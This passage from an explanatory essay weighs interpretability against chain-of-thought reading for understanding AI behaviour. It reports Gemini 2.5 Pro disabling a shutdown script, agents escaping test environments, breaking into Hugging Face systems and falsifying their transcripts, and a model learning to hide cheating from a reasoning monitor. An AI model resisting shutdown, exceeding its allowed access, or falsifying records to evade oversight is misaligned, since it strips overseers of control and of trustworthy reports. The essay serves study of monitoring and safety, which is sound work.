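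This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at choosing when to do so. To test the idea, Venhoff and Arcuschin let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack. At those points, they used a steering vector to push the base model to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is a short description of what training added, and it applies to thousands of tokens at once. It doesn't explain how the reasoning model detects that a step needs rechecking.

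### Written reasoning as a rival description

The text a model generates before it answers, often called its chain of thought, is a description of its reasoning. It is in plain language, covers the whole of a long task and needs no special tools to read. It is also part of the mechanism that produces the answer, because the model computes each new token from the text before it.

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior without examining its activations. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. While solving a series of mathematics problems, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and in some runs it disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always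 complied, so they did not go on to examine its activations. Changing the prompt was also an intervention, and it tested the explanation directly. The team no longer believes that methods which look inside a model are inherently more rigorous.

Written reasoning was also the main evidence about an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the official reports. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

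The transcripts were not entirely reliable, however. The agents believed a scorer would read them, so they had researched ways to falsify or delete them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed others that were harder to detect. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

Even if nobody had saved the activations, investigators could in principle have recomputed them by running the transcripts through the model again. But METR had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers had no access either. Falsified passages in the transcripts would also have undermined this method, because activations computed from altered text differ from those that produced the behaviour.

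Even an untouched transcript may leave out more of the reasoning as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. This should have some limit, because a model has a fixed number of layers and can do only so much computation before it produces a token, so a long enough calculation has to pass through the text. But better models may need to write down fewer of the steps, and the steps they do write may not be in a form that people can follow.

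Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its chain of thought and penalised signs of cheating. With a strong penalty, the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the cheating had mostly stopped. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

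Activations are therefore most useful when there is reason to doubt the model's text. In the experiment with the rigged arithmetic tool, an attribution graph could fill in what Opus 4.6's answer left out. That experiment involved a single sum, and no comparable check exists for a whole agentic task.

### What the methods deliver now

Researchers can already diagnose some behaviours in commercial models, as the audit of Opus 4.6 showed. Diagnosis can also show that a safety measure has not worked as intended. Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" on open models, which means training a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. A model that merely hides the knowledge may do as badly on a test as one that has lost it. By examining neurons, they found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge through something like a backdoor.

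In its assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. But it found that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models, and it suspects that changes to the training environments are responsible.

Monitors are the other main use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect from activations when a model is cheating to earn a higher score, quickly enough to use while the model runs. As with the sleeper agent, accurate detection does not establish what the model knows, so the title claims more than a probe can show. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

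None of these methods can prove that a model lacks a dangerous tendency. Nanda thinks the field had become too fixed on the narrow goal of understanding a model so completely that researchers could rule out deception. Without a complete account, a researcher can only search for the tendency and report not finding it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the search would miss. Even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked features for many of the London boroughs, so the absence of a feature for some kind of deception would be weak evidence that the model lacks that tendency.

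Sampling can miss rare behaviour even with a perfect detector. If the detector finds nothing in 10,000 randomly chosen responses, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a service that produces a million responses a day, that could mean up to about 300 cases daily. If the detector catches only half of all cases, the upper bound rises to about 600. Nobody knows the catch rate for a behaviour with no known examples, and the calculation doesn't cover requests unlike those in the sample.

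Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that its models were capable of misbehaviour as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents. The company has since added tests for it, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. Such tests can catch a repeat of a known failure, but someone has to think of a new kind of failure before they can test for it.
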